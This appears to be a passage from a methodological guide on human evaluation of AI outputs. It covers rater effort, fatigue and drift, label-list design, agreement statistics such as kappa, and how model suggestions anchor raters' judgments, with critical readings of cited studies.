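The separate scores help explain a surprising total. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean literature scored 24 essays by AI and six by school students on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays had higher totals, but scores for form were close to the maximum and the readers agreed only weakly on three criteria. The readers also knew which essays came from AI. The paper recommends that researchers report which criteria produced a total, where scores are close to the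 maximum and where readers disagree.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two protocols by using a rubric to guide a comparison. A lawyer would check both outputs against the rubric and then choose the better one, taking into account anything the rubric had missed. The verdicts on each item would record some of the reasons for the choice, though the outputs' length could still influence it.

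## Effort per judgment, fatigue and drift in long sessions

Raters spend effort on reading, keeping the criteria in mind, checking facts and entering the answer, as well as on deciding how good an output is. Each format makes some of these steps longer and others shorter.

### The steps of one judgment

| Format | Reading | Criteria to keep in mind | Checking facts | Deciding | Entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
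| Pointwise rating | one output | what counts, and what each score means | anything doubtful | where the output belongs on the scale | one click |
| Binary judgment | one output | one standard | anything that could change the answer | above or below the standard | one click |
| Pairwise comparison | two outputs | what counts | mostly points on which the outputs differ | which is better | one click |
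| Rubric | one output, often more than once | only the item on the screen | whatever the items mention | one decision per item | one click per item |

Scoring relies heavily on memory. A rater who gives a 3 has to remember what a 3 means and what scores similar outputs received earlier, and often neither is on the screen. In a comparison, the rater judges two outputs against each other instead of against a remembered standard, but has to remember the first output while reading the second.

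Checking facts can take longer than all the other steps together. Suppose it takes one minute to read each paracetamol answer and two minutes to look up the daily limit. Two raters who score one answer each spend six minutes in total. A single rater who compares the answers spends four, because one search covers both answers. If a rubric item states the correct limit, raters don't have to search, because whoever wrote the rubric has already done it. This saves time overall only if many raters use the same rubric.

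### What a reliable conclusion costs

At the median times in the law study, ordering three outputs takes about 14 minutes with a rubric (3 × 4.73) and about 6 minutes with pairwise comparisons (3 × 1.92). Each output appeared in two of the three pairs, so the lawyers may have remembered it and only skimmed it the second time. Comparing two unfamiliar outputs could therefore take longer than 1.92 minutes.

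Time per answer is a poor measure of cost, because developers need a reliable conclusion and some protocols need many more answers to reach one. Suppose each judgment of a pair is right with probability p and raters make their errors independently. For the majority to have a 95% chance of being right, the number of judgments has to be about

n = 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The table shows this for one pair of outputs from the law study, treating the intended order as correct. Judging a pair with a rubric requires two scores.

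| Protocol | Chance that one judgment is right | Judgments needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 66.9% | 21 | 40 minutes |
| Comparing, without the advantage of length | about 56% | 185 | 6 hours |
| Rubric | 54.2% | 380 | 60 hours |

The rubric figure is rough, because ties counted as half a win and the researchers did not test how length affected the rubric scores. The work needed for comparisons depends heavily on what counts as right. If length explains as much of the lawyers' choices as the follow-up test suggested, reaching the same conclusion takes about nine times as much work.

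Slowing raters down can therefore reduce the total cost if it makes them more accurate. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% cuts the number of judgments needed from about 270 to 65. A reference answer that raised accuracy this much would save money even if it doubled the time per judgment.

### Effort that the screen adds

Raters spend some of their effort on using the interface. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched and interviewed the 20 participants in Popp and colleagues' comparison of four rating methods. To see the definition of a criterion, participants had to hold the pointer over a small icon and wait. If they clicked it, the page jumped back to the top. Many didn't find the definitions until an experimenter pointed them out. People who scored texts or compared them in pairs also had to keep scrolling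 up to reread the material, and all five in the scoring group complained about it.

The researchers then redesigned the scoring task. The texts stayed in view, the definitions opened with a click, and all the questions fitted into one grid, which halved the length of the page. Five new people rated the same eight texts on the same ten criteria. They gave the middle score 33 times out of 400 (8%), compared with 59 out of 400 (15%) in the original group.

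Clearer definitions could explain the drop in middle scores, because a rater who has not understood a criterion may well choose the middle of the scale. But a single member of the first group who habitually gave a 3 to a third of the questions could also account for the difference of 26 middle scores. The researchers also replaced the separate labels for each criterion with a scale of agreement, so a 3 no longer meant the same thing.

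Agreement between raters rose only from 0.965 to 0.975, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The paper gives the same confidence interval, −0.18 to 0.26, for both figures. This must be a mistake, because the interval contains neither figure.

The new group took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more. Their comments averaged 177 words, compared with 52 before. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the redesign made people think more slowly and therefore more accurately. Having to explain a score might have that effect with any layout. Two of the five still had trouble finding the definitions.

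In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the type of text affected self-reported effort more clearly than the assessment format did. They had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for an AI judge and check its verdicts. Each person worked on three kinds of text, once with the judge assessing outputs directly and once with it comparing them in pairs. After each task, participants answered three questions adapted from the NASA-TLX on a five-point scale. Reported load was 0.78 points higher for article summaries than for answers to staff questions. The difference between direct and pairwise assessment was not significant (p = 0.10), though with 15 people the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

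These participants were designing an evaluation, which is different work from judging outputs for hours. Seven preferred direct assessment, four preferred comparison, and the others said it depended on the task. One who preferred comparison found a single sentence of criteria easier to write than a rubric.

### Satisficing

Raters can also save effort by skipping steps. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick described this behaviour in 1991 and called it satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. In Krosnick's account, a careful survey respondent works out what a question means, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgment and matches it to one of the available answers. A respondent who satisfices goes through these steps less thoroughly, or skips the search and the judgment and picks an answer that looks reasonable. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder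 and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls.

People judging AI outputs can save the most effort by not reading to the end and not checking facts. The easy answer then depends on the format. It may be a 3 or a 4 on a scale, a "yes" for any text without an obvious fault, the longer of two outputs, or "met" for one rubric item after another.

Satisficing does more harm when raters' low-effort choices favour one side. Suppose careful raters prefer a short answer to a long one 70% of the time, but 30% of all judgments come from people who are satisficing. If those people choose at random, the short answer still wins 64% of the votes. If they always choose the longer answer, the short one wins only 49%, which reverses the result. Raters who always choose the longer answer will pass any check item where that answer is better, so only check items where the longer answer is clearly worse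 can catch them.

### Learning, fatigue, drift and carry-over

Raters' ability and motivation change as they work, so their last answers may differ from their first even if the outputs are equally good. This can happen for at least four reasons: raters learn the task, they get tired, their standards drift, or the item they just saw affects how they judge the next one (carry-over).

Annotators can improve during a session as they learn the task. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite findings that labels become more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per item drops quickly and then levels off. In their own analysis of labels from 44 students, who had each classified 50, 150 or 500 tweets, they compared an early phase with a late one. They excluded any labels after the late phase to avoid the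 effects of fatigue, so the comparison can't show when learning stops and fatigue sets in.

If raters see the outputs in random order, each change should leave a different trace in the data:

| Change | Accuracy on check items | Average score | Time per item | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | rises | may move either way | falls, then levels off | most of the gain remains |
| Fatigue | falls | may stay the same | may rise or fall | accuracy recovers |
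| Drifting standard | depends on where the standard started | moves up or down | may stay the same | the new standard remains |
| Carry-over | no trend | no trend | no trend | the first item is free of it |

A researcher needs both good and bad check items to separate fatigue from drift. Suppose Ana, the rater from the earlier example, accepts 84% of good answers and 31% of bad ones in the first hour. In the third hour, she accepts 69% of the good ones. If she now accepts 16% of the bad ones, her d′ is still 1.5 and she has become stricter. If she still accepts 31% of the bad ones, her threshold has not moved, but her d′ has fallen to 1.0, so she has become worse at telling good answers from bad. Her acceptance rate for good answers can't distinguish the two cases because it is 69% in both.

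Timing is much weaker evidence. A rater who speeds up may have learned the task or may have stopped reading. A tired rater may also slow down because they have to reread the text.

To test for carry-over, the researcher can instead check whether an output's score depends on the quality of the output just before it. In random order, the quality of one output is unrelated to the quality of the next, so any such dependence must come from the rater. The researcher should measure the earlier output's quality with other people's scores, because a good mood that lasted for ten items would also make the same rater's neighbouring scores alike. Knowles and Lo's repeated sentence, which scored slightly lower after damaged translations, may be an example of carry-over.

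Random order also prevents drift from favouring one model. Suppose a rater becomes steadily stricter, and scores are half a point lower by the end of the session. If all of model A's outputs come in the first half and all of model B's in the second, A gains a 0.25-point advantage. In random order, both models lose 0.25 points on average, so the comparison stays fair. But the scores are still too low to compare with a fixed pass mark or with last month's results.

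### Longer runs of the same label

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training batch, the students worked through seven batches of 500 tweets over about ten weeks. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches.

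The researchers take the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought. Runs clearly grew longer for two students, but the trend was weaker for the third. The same two produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling fastest.

However, runs also get longer when the labels become less varied. If tweets come in random order, the expected length of a run is

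1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. The squared shares add up to 0.38, so chance alone would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. In a batch with 8% positive, 37% negative and 55% neutral labels, the average would be 1.8. The mix of tweets might have changed like this, or a student's standard might have drifted until they labeled mildly critical tweets as neutral. Runs could also be longer because tweets about the same event came one after another.

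A researcher can test for autopilot by shuffling the labels within each batch many times and checking whether runs of the same label are longer in the real order than in the shuffled ones. This test rules out changes in the mix of labels between batches as the cause of long runs, but it doesn't rule out clusters of similar tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues published timestamped labels, so anyone can run this test on their data.

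The fall in agreement also has several possible causes. The students worked at their own pace, and agreement depended strongly on the time between labels of the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last of the three labels | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In the last batch, the average gap was over 20 days. Based on the table, we would expect a kappa of about 0.65 for such a batch regardless of its place in the sequence, and the actual kappa was only slightly lower. But the long gaps came mostly from later batches, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of weeks of work. The researchers also report that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines at the university.

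The kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a task in which the border between negative and neutral is often unclear. The three annotators reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they were probably working in the same sitting. The labelling software hid their answers from one another, but they may have talked. If they did, some of the early agreement came from discussion, and part of the later fall in agreement was a return to independent judgment.

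Faster labelling does not explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest gain in speed came between the first and second full batches, while agreement was still high, which looks like learning. On single tweets, the students worked equally fast whether or not they agreed. Lower agreement doesn't prove that anyone became less accurate, since three equally careful people can drift towards different standards. Including tweets with known answers and repeating some tweets would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

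### What hidden repeats and check items can detect

A hidden repeat is an item that a rater has already judged and sees again without warning. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of how often research papers contain the phrase "rather than". Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing whether each came from 2019 or 2026. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early items came back later under new identifiers.

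One annotator gave the same label on 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other annotator did so on 67. Few of the changes involved the label "annoying". The first annotator switched to it three times and away from it four times, while the second switched to it twice and never away from it. On this evidence, neither annotator's standard drifted much within a batch.

However, 80 repeats can reveal only a large drift. The first annotator changed seven judgments to or from "annoying", and all seven would have had to go in the same direction to be clear evidence of drift. That would have been a shift of about nine percentage points, which is large for an annotator who found only 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying.

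The repeats also couldn't show a change between batches, because both showings of an item came in the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The rise may be due to chance, since the trend across the whole order had a p-value of 0.07, or to the different items in the second batch. Repeating some first-batch items in the second would have helped to show whether the annotator's judgments had shifted.

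Repeated items can also understate drift, because a rater who recognises one may repeat the old answer even though their standard has changed. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test people for position bias because they might remember the pairs when they saw them again in reverse order. Repeats work best if they are far apart and not especially memorable, so an ordinary email is a better choice than a striking poem.

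Unlike hidden repeats, check items measure accuracy, but they also take up rating time. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people marked errors in generated text in batches of 32 examples. Seven of the 32 (22%) were check items that the research team had annotated beforehand.

Seven check items are too few to tell whether one person is getting tired. If each item is scored right or wrong, a rater who is 90% accurate has an 85% chance of getting at least six right, but a rater who is 70% accurate still has a 33% chance. Seven items per rater are enough to test the protocol across many raters. With 60 raters, a fall in accuracy from 90% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second would be much larger than chance usually produces.

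### Session limits, breaks, calibration and revision

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends limiting session length and monitoring raters for drift, without specifying a maximum length. Wu and Aji did not compare their limit of 20 judgments with a shorter or longer one. The law study also did not test other lengths for its queue of 30 tasks, which would take about five hours at the median times.

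The measurements of change over time described above also come from tweets and short passages. Someone who reads long AI reports may tire after far fewer items, so a limit on the number of items per session doesn't carry over from one kind of output to another.

A designer can find a limit on session length by placing check items at random throughout a pilot session and looking for the point where accuracy starts to fall. The designer has to compare the same raters over time, because if careless raters leave early, average accuracy can rise towards the end even while everyone who stays is getting worse.

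*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that assigns items to annotators based partly on their mood and fatigue. The system reduced errors, but the annotators were simulated and were assumed to perform 2% or 4% worse when fatigued. The result shows that such a system could help if fatigue has an effect of that size, but not that fatigue has that effect on real raters.

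Abdulmumin and colleagues propose a rest break or a discussion when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. They have not tested this threshold, and an ordinary change in the mix of labels could push the average above it. A threshold based on run lengths in shuffled copies of the same labels would cause fewer false alarms. The benefit of a break is easy to measure with check items. Accuracy on them should recover if the problem was fatigue, but a break alone would probably not restore it if the rater's standard had drifted.

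They also suggest that all raters finish a batch within 48 hours, or even work through it together online. This would probably raise agreement, but if the students agreed so closely in the early batches because they talked, it might not make the labels more accurate.

Their proposal for calibration items has a stronger rationale. Raters would relabel a small fixed set of training items at the start of each batch. This would reveal changes between batches, which Zamaraeva and colleagues' repeats could not, and let raters discuss a shift before it affected hundreds of labels. Neither team tested it, and raters who see the same set seven times will remember the answers. Replacing some of the items each time would reduce that problem.

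Letting raters revise their earlier ratings makes sense when drift comes partly from learning. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research on "criteria drift", in which people change their criteria as they see more outputs. In their own study, the most common change under direct assessment was making a definition more specific (37% of changes). A rater may know better what a good answer looks like after seeing 30 than after seeing three, and the first three should be judged by the same standard as the rest.

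The sources include no measurement of how much revision improves ratings, and revising takes time. A quicker option is to start with practice items and discard those ratings. If raters do revise, the software should keep both versions, because the difference between them indicates how far the rater's standard has shifted.

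## Choosing among many labels

A rater who spots the false daily limit in the polished paracetamol answer may also have to classify the fault. A long list of labels may include factual error, wrong number and unsafe medical advice, and the 6-gram limit could fit all three.

Raters choose among many labels when they sort outputs by type of harm, mark errors in translations, tag conversations by topic or name the emotions in a text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers lists of 20 and 41 topics for excerpts from community conversations. Raters for GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, chose from 27 emotions plus "neutral".

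### What happens as the list grows

Raters who can't keep the whole list in mind mark the labels they remember and miss others that apply. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe this problem in labeling types of harm. Their rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines, and they argue that people given so much detail fall back on intuition. They also examined 91 cases in which most of the human raters disagreed with most of a panel of language models. Some raters had treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they labeled a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime.

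Raters who interpret a comment the same way can still choose different labels when the options include near-synonyms. GoEmotions, for example, includes both anger and annoyance. If two raters each choose between those two labels at random, with equal probability, they will agree only half the time.

Labels near the top of a list can also be chosen more often because of their position. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which people picked the traits that described them from a list in varying order. On average, 57% chose whichever trait came first and 42% chose whichever came last. This difference was unusually large; across 40 such questions in Pew's surveys, it averaged 3 percentage points. Giving each rater a different order and keeping it fixed throughout the session spreads the effect across labels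 and still lets raters learn where each label is.

*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil et al., 2024) tested the effect of list length. One group of 29 people labeled Reddit comments using a list of 11 emotions, and another group of 29 labeled the same comments using a list of 30.

| | 11 labels | 30 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 25.0 |
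| Overlap between two raters' labels | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Comments for which raters felt restricted by the options | 33.5% | 11.6% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 6.17 |

Overlap is the number of labels both raters chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Part of the fall in overlap as the list of labels grows is due to chance, because two people who each pick one label at random match 9% of the time with 11 labels and 3% with 30.

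People reported that the long list was more mentally demanding, but they spent only about 0.4 seconds on each additional label, which is too little to consider each one properly. The short list lacked a word that people wanted for a third of the comments, so some of their closer agreement with that list was on labels that didn't quite fit.

### Agreement when most boxes are empty

Suppose two raters check 100 outputs against 20 types of harm. That makes 2,000 boxes, and each rater ticks 150 of them.

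| | Rater 2: ticked | Rater 2: empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: ticked | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Rater 1: empty | 75 | 1,775 | 1,850 |
| Total | 150 | 1,850 | 2,000 |

The raters agree on 1,850 of 2,000 boxes, or 92.5%, but when one of them finds a harm, the other finds it only half the time. In nearly all the boxes they agree on, neither found a harm. Ticking boxes at random at the same rates would produce 86% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.46.

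Kappa for a single rare label is unstable. If each rater uses a label on only two of the 100 outputs, one or two judgments decide the result:

| Outputs both raters labelled | Outputs only one labelled | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

If neither rater ever uses a label, raw agreement on it is 100% and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how AI models refuse requests, where two annotators never used the label "hedge".

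*Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) shows how misleading raw agreement can be. Two people judged whether each of 100 machine-generated categories was novel. They agreed on 74% of them, but kappa was only 0.189. One person called 27 categories novel and the other called 11 novel. Of the 32 categories that at least one of them called novel, they agreed on 6.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree closely, if nearly all items get the same label. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a language model closely matched the human consensus on whether responses were relevant. Kappa was still only 0.630, well below that for most other labels, because nearly all the responses were relevant. It helps to publish how many times each rater used a label and how many of those uses coincided.

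Studying a rare label properly requires more examples of it. For each harm, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that an automatic filter had flagged and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless, then weighted the results to match normal traffic. This weighting can make a few cases very influential. If the 1,000 conversations classified as harmless represent 99,000, one harmful conversation among them counts as 99.

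### One list or a question for each label

When a rater leaves a box empty on a select-all list, the label may not apply, the rater may be undecided, or the rater may have overlooked it. Asking a yes-or-no question about every label removes this ambiguity but takes longer.

Survey researchers have compared the two layouts for decades. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons with university students. The students marked an average of 4.1 options on select-all lists and said yes to 5.0 when each option had its own question, but the separate questions took about two and a half times as long. Students given a select-all list of 15 sports spent only 5.5 seconds on it.

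Students who answered select-all lists more quickly also favoured options near the top. Smyth and colleagues take this as a sign of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer.

People may simply like to agree, so more yes answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Lau and Kennedy addressed this by asking 4,581 American adults about unpleasant events, such as losing a home, which people are more likely to leave out than to invent. Yes-or-no questions produced rates 8 percentage points higher on average, and these higher rates were probably closer to the truth. The order of events from most to least common hardly changed.

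Answers about vaguer descriptions depended more on the question format. In another Pew survey, 78% of people said yes when asked whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44% ticked the statement on a list. Judgments about labels such as "condescending" or "manipulative" may also vary with the format more than reports of a concrete event such as a bankruptcy.

In *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with a sample of the British public and interviewed some of the participants afterwards. They warn that the quality of yes-or-no answers has limits too.

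### Two labels on one screen or two

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested layout on a task much closer to judging AI outputs. They randomly assigned each of 917 people to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
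| Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as the survey research would predict. When people went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used each label more often if it came in the first pass. Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue reduced labeling in the second pass.

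The experiment doesn't show why the single screen produced fewer labels. People may have stopped after ticking one box, or seeing the two labels together may have made them exaggerate the difference. The hate speech button always came first, so its position may also have mattered. An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues found the opposite for offensive language, with labeling rates of 40.0% on one screen and 33.8% to 35.4% on two. Layout therefore seems to matter even with two labels, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict.

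Majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Different people worked in each layout, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if the layout had been the same. Nobody tested a second group in the same layout to measure how much.

The researchers also trained a separate version of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. When they tested each version on labels from all five layouts, the one trained on single-screen labels detected offensive language with 77.2% accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets), compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. It was the least accurate version even on test labels from its own layout. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and no training layout was clearly best.

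### Many questions after one viewing

If raters are asked about dozens of labels one at a time, each output has to be read dozens of times. *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) measured the trade-off between repeated viewings and longer lists of questions, using short videos of people at home. Crowdworkers answered between 1 and 52 questions after each viewing, until every video had answers to all 52.

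| | 1 question per viewing | 52 questions per viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Known activities that workers marked | 56.3% | 45.0% |
| Marked activities that were really there | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Working time per video, in minutes | 8.61 | 1.10 |

Workers found fewer activities with the long list, and the sharpest drop came after five to seven questions, but they also reported fewer activities that weren't there. Workers who saw one question at a time answered "no" repeatedly, worried that they were doing something wrong, and may have said "yes" on weak evidence. In a related test with three questions per viewing, the researchers added questions whose answer was known to be "yes" until about a third of all questions had that answer. Workers then found more activities, made fewer false claims and worked faster.

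Several workers could complete the long list in the time one pass with single questions took. How a researcher combines their answers matters a great deal. If each of three workers independently spots an activity 45% of the time, at least one of them spots it 83% of the time, but a majority does so only 43% of the time. A majority vote would therefore miss slightly more labels than one worker would.

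When one mark was enough to count an activity as present, three passes found 76.7% of the known activities and five found 85.3%. If workers' misses were independent, five passes would have found about 95%, so people must tend to miss the same things. Accepting any single mark also lets in more false ones. The share of marked activities that were really there fell from 83.8% with three passes to 81.2% with five.

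In a test with 26 questions, requiring a yes or no for each one lowered the share of known activities that workers found from 63.3% to 55.7% and raised the time from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes. This is the reverse of the survey results. The extra clicks may interfere with workers' memory of what happened in a video, whereas a student answering a survey already knows which sports she follows. Judging an AI output is more like labeling a video. A long answer also takes time to read, and Sigurdsson and colleagues found that the advantage of asking many questions at once grew with the length of the video.

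### Broad categories first

Workers could manage the long list of 157 activities partly because it was arranged as a tree, with the activities grouped under 52 broad questions, such as whether someone was handling a book. Only workers who said yes saw the follow-up options, such as opening or closing it. If each question takes about a second and a worker says yes to four groups of about four activities, the tree takes roughly 70 seconds to answer, compared with 157 for a flat list.

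The weakness of a tree is that a rater who picks the wrong broad category won't see the right narrow label. If raters pick the right broad category 90% of the time, and then the right narrow label 90% of the time, they reach the right label only 81% of the time. Some labels also fit under two branches. Unsafe dosage advice could come under "medical" or "factual error", and raters who look in different places will seem to disagree.

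Follow-up questions can discourage honest answers too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites survey research in which people learned to avoid answers that brought more work. This is harder to do when all the broad questions come before any follow-ups. Sigurdsson and colleagues did not compare their tree with a flat list. Schroeder and colleagues also grouped their 20 topics under seven questions and their 41 topics under nine, but agreement was still only low to medium, depending on the topic.

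### Translation errors with and without categories

Translation researchers have tested what happens when raters don't have to categorize errors. In the standard scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark the faulty words, choose a category such as terminology or style, and label the error minor or major. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and label their severity without choosing a category, then give a score from 0 to 100.

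*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared ESA with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) on English–German translations from 12 AI systems and one human source. Ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM, and other bilingual annotators and translators used ESA.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment, in seconds | 49 | 34 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in an earlier expert evaluation | 94.9% | 94.9% |
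| Planted errors that raters marked | 76% | 56% |
| Damaged translations that scored below the original | 78% | 86% |
| Same rater two months later, rank correlation of scores | 0.207 | 0.149 |
| Same rater two months later, linear correlation of scores | 0.189 | 0.403 |

ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did and took less time. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the time saved mainly to ESA's lack of error categories, but different people used the two schemes, so some of the saving may come from differences between the raters. The MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage. Given the differences in time and pay, an ESA segment cost about a third as much as an MQM segment.

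The gain in agreement is less certain. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better than MQM on every measure, but their table shows a lower rank correlation for ESA when raters repeated their work. ESA had a higher rank correlation between different groups of raters (0.254 against 0.116 for MQM), but the MQM figure comes from comparing their raters with an earlier group that used different software and marked over six times as many errors.

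The MQM raters' main difficulty was finding the same errors again, and they were more consistent about an error's category than its severity. When they repeated their work, only 29.3% of the errors they marked overlapped with one they had marked before. The category also matched in 18.9% of cases, and the severity in 16.9%. So when raters found an error again, they repeated its category about 64% of the time and its severity about 58%, yet ESA keeps the severity. Categories were even more consistent within a single round of work. When Song and colleagues' translators saw one translation at a time and marked the same error in two of them, they gave it the same category about 92% of the time.

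ESA loses information about the types of errors in a translation. In the earlier expert evaluation, 60% of the errors in the human translation concerned fluency or style, which suggests that it conveyed the meaning better than its error count implied. ESA would have recorded the errors but not this pattern. Kocmi and colleagues point out that someone can sort the marked errors into categories later, but ESA raters often lowered the score for a planted error without marking it. ESA's developers have evidently accepted the loss, since the 2026 version by Zouhar and colleagues still has no categories.

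### When broad labels are enough

A broad label is not always easier to apply. Berlin and Swanda had people label 392 conversations from a safety test and counted how often three raters disagreed on whether the user intended a given kind of harm. They disagreed in 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs. The low figure for hate speech means little, because the test has no section on it and raters probably agreed mostly that there was none. Breadth may partly explain the high figure for non-violent crime. When a language model applied different definitions of that category to the same conversations, any two definitions gave different labels in 21% to 59% of cases, which Berlin and Swanda attribute to the category's breadth. They trace the raters' mistakes, though, to treating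 categories as alternatives and to flagging text that only sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target.

For non-violent crime, three language models given the same rules disagreed less often, in 8.4% of conversations. The comparison is biased in the models' favour, because the researchers had developed the rules by revising passages on which models disagreed.

Merging levels of severity doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate how harmful prompts were on a four-point scale, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points. Reducing the scale to safe or harmful removed many of these disagreements, but kappa was still only 0.55. The researchers had chosen prompts that a strong safety filter had misjudged, so many were borderline under any scheme. By contrast, the two annotators in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* judged whether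 the model had complied with the request, which is a broad question with a concrete answer, and they agreed on all 100 responses.

Broad labels are enough when a finer distinction would not change what anyone does. If a company blocks both hate speech and harassment, confusing the two doesn't change what gets blocked. A pilot with the full list can show which labels to merge, because researchers can combine narrow labels afterwards but can't split broad ones without reviewing the outputs again. One label is enough if merging two removes most of the disagreement and both lead to the same action.

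A developer who wants to fix a model usually needs to know which types of error it makes, because the total can stay the same while wrong doses become more common and clumsy sentences become less common. One affordable compromise is to have raters mark faults in every output and have specialists name the type for a random sample of those faults. With 200 sampled faults, the estimate for a type that makes up 30% of them has a margin of error of about six percentage points. A type that makes up 1% would appear only about twice, so measuring a rare but dangerous fault requires a separate question about it on every output.

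## How model suggestions change raters' answers

A model can propose labels so that raters don't have to memorise a long list. For the polished paracetamol answer, a rating tool might print "suggested label: factual error" beside the text, select that label in advance, highlight the sentence with the 6-gram limit, or add a written critique that gives the correct limit of 4 grams. Or it might show only a passage from the official dosing guidance and leave the verdict to the rater.

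People who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, an effect Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called anchoring in 1974. If the tool had suggested "no errors", a rater who would otherwise have looked up the limit might not have done so.

### Good suggestions and bad ones

A rater who follows a suggestion may have checked it and found it right. To tell justified reliance from anchoring, a researcher has to know whether the model was right:

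| | Rater follows the suggestion | Rater does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | help accepted | help refused (under-reliance) |
| Model wrong | error let through (possible over-reliance) | error resisted |

The lower left cell is labeled "possible" over-reliance because the rater might have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Measuring the suggestion's effect therefore also requires a second group of raters who judge the same outputs without it.

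Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 answers correctly. Raters working alone judge 75% of those 80 correctly and 60% of the other 20, for a total of 72. With the model's suggestions, they judge 90% of the 80 and 35% of the 20 correctly, for a total of 79. Accuracy rises by seven points, but raters miss 13 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8. If the model had judged only 50 answers correctly and the raters' percentages had stayed the same, its suggestions would have lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 62.5%.

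Wrong suggestions also have more opportunities to change people's answers, because they more often contradict what the rater already thinks. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people and a model agreed on 69.6% of the images that the model labelled correctly, but on only 44.9% of those it labelled wrongly.

### Suggested topics for conversations

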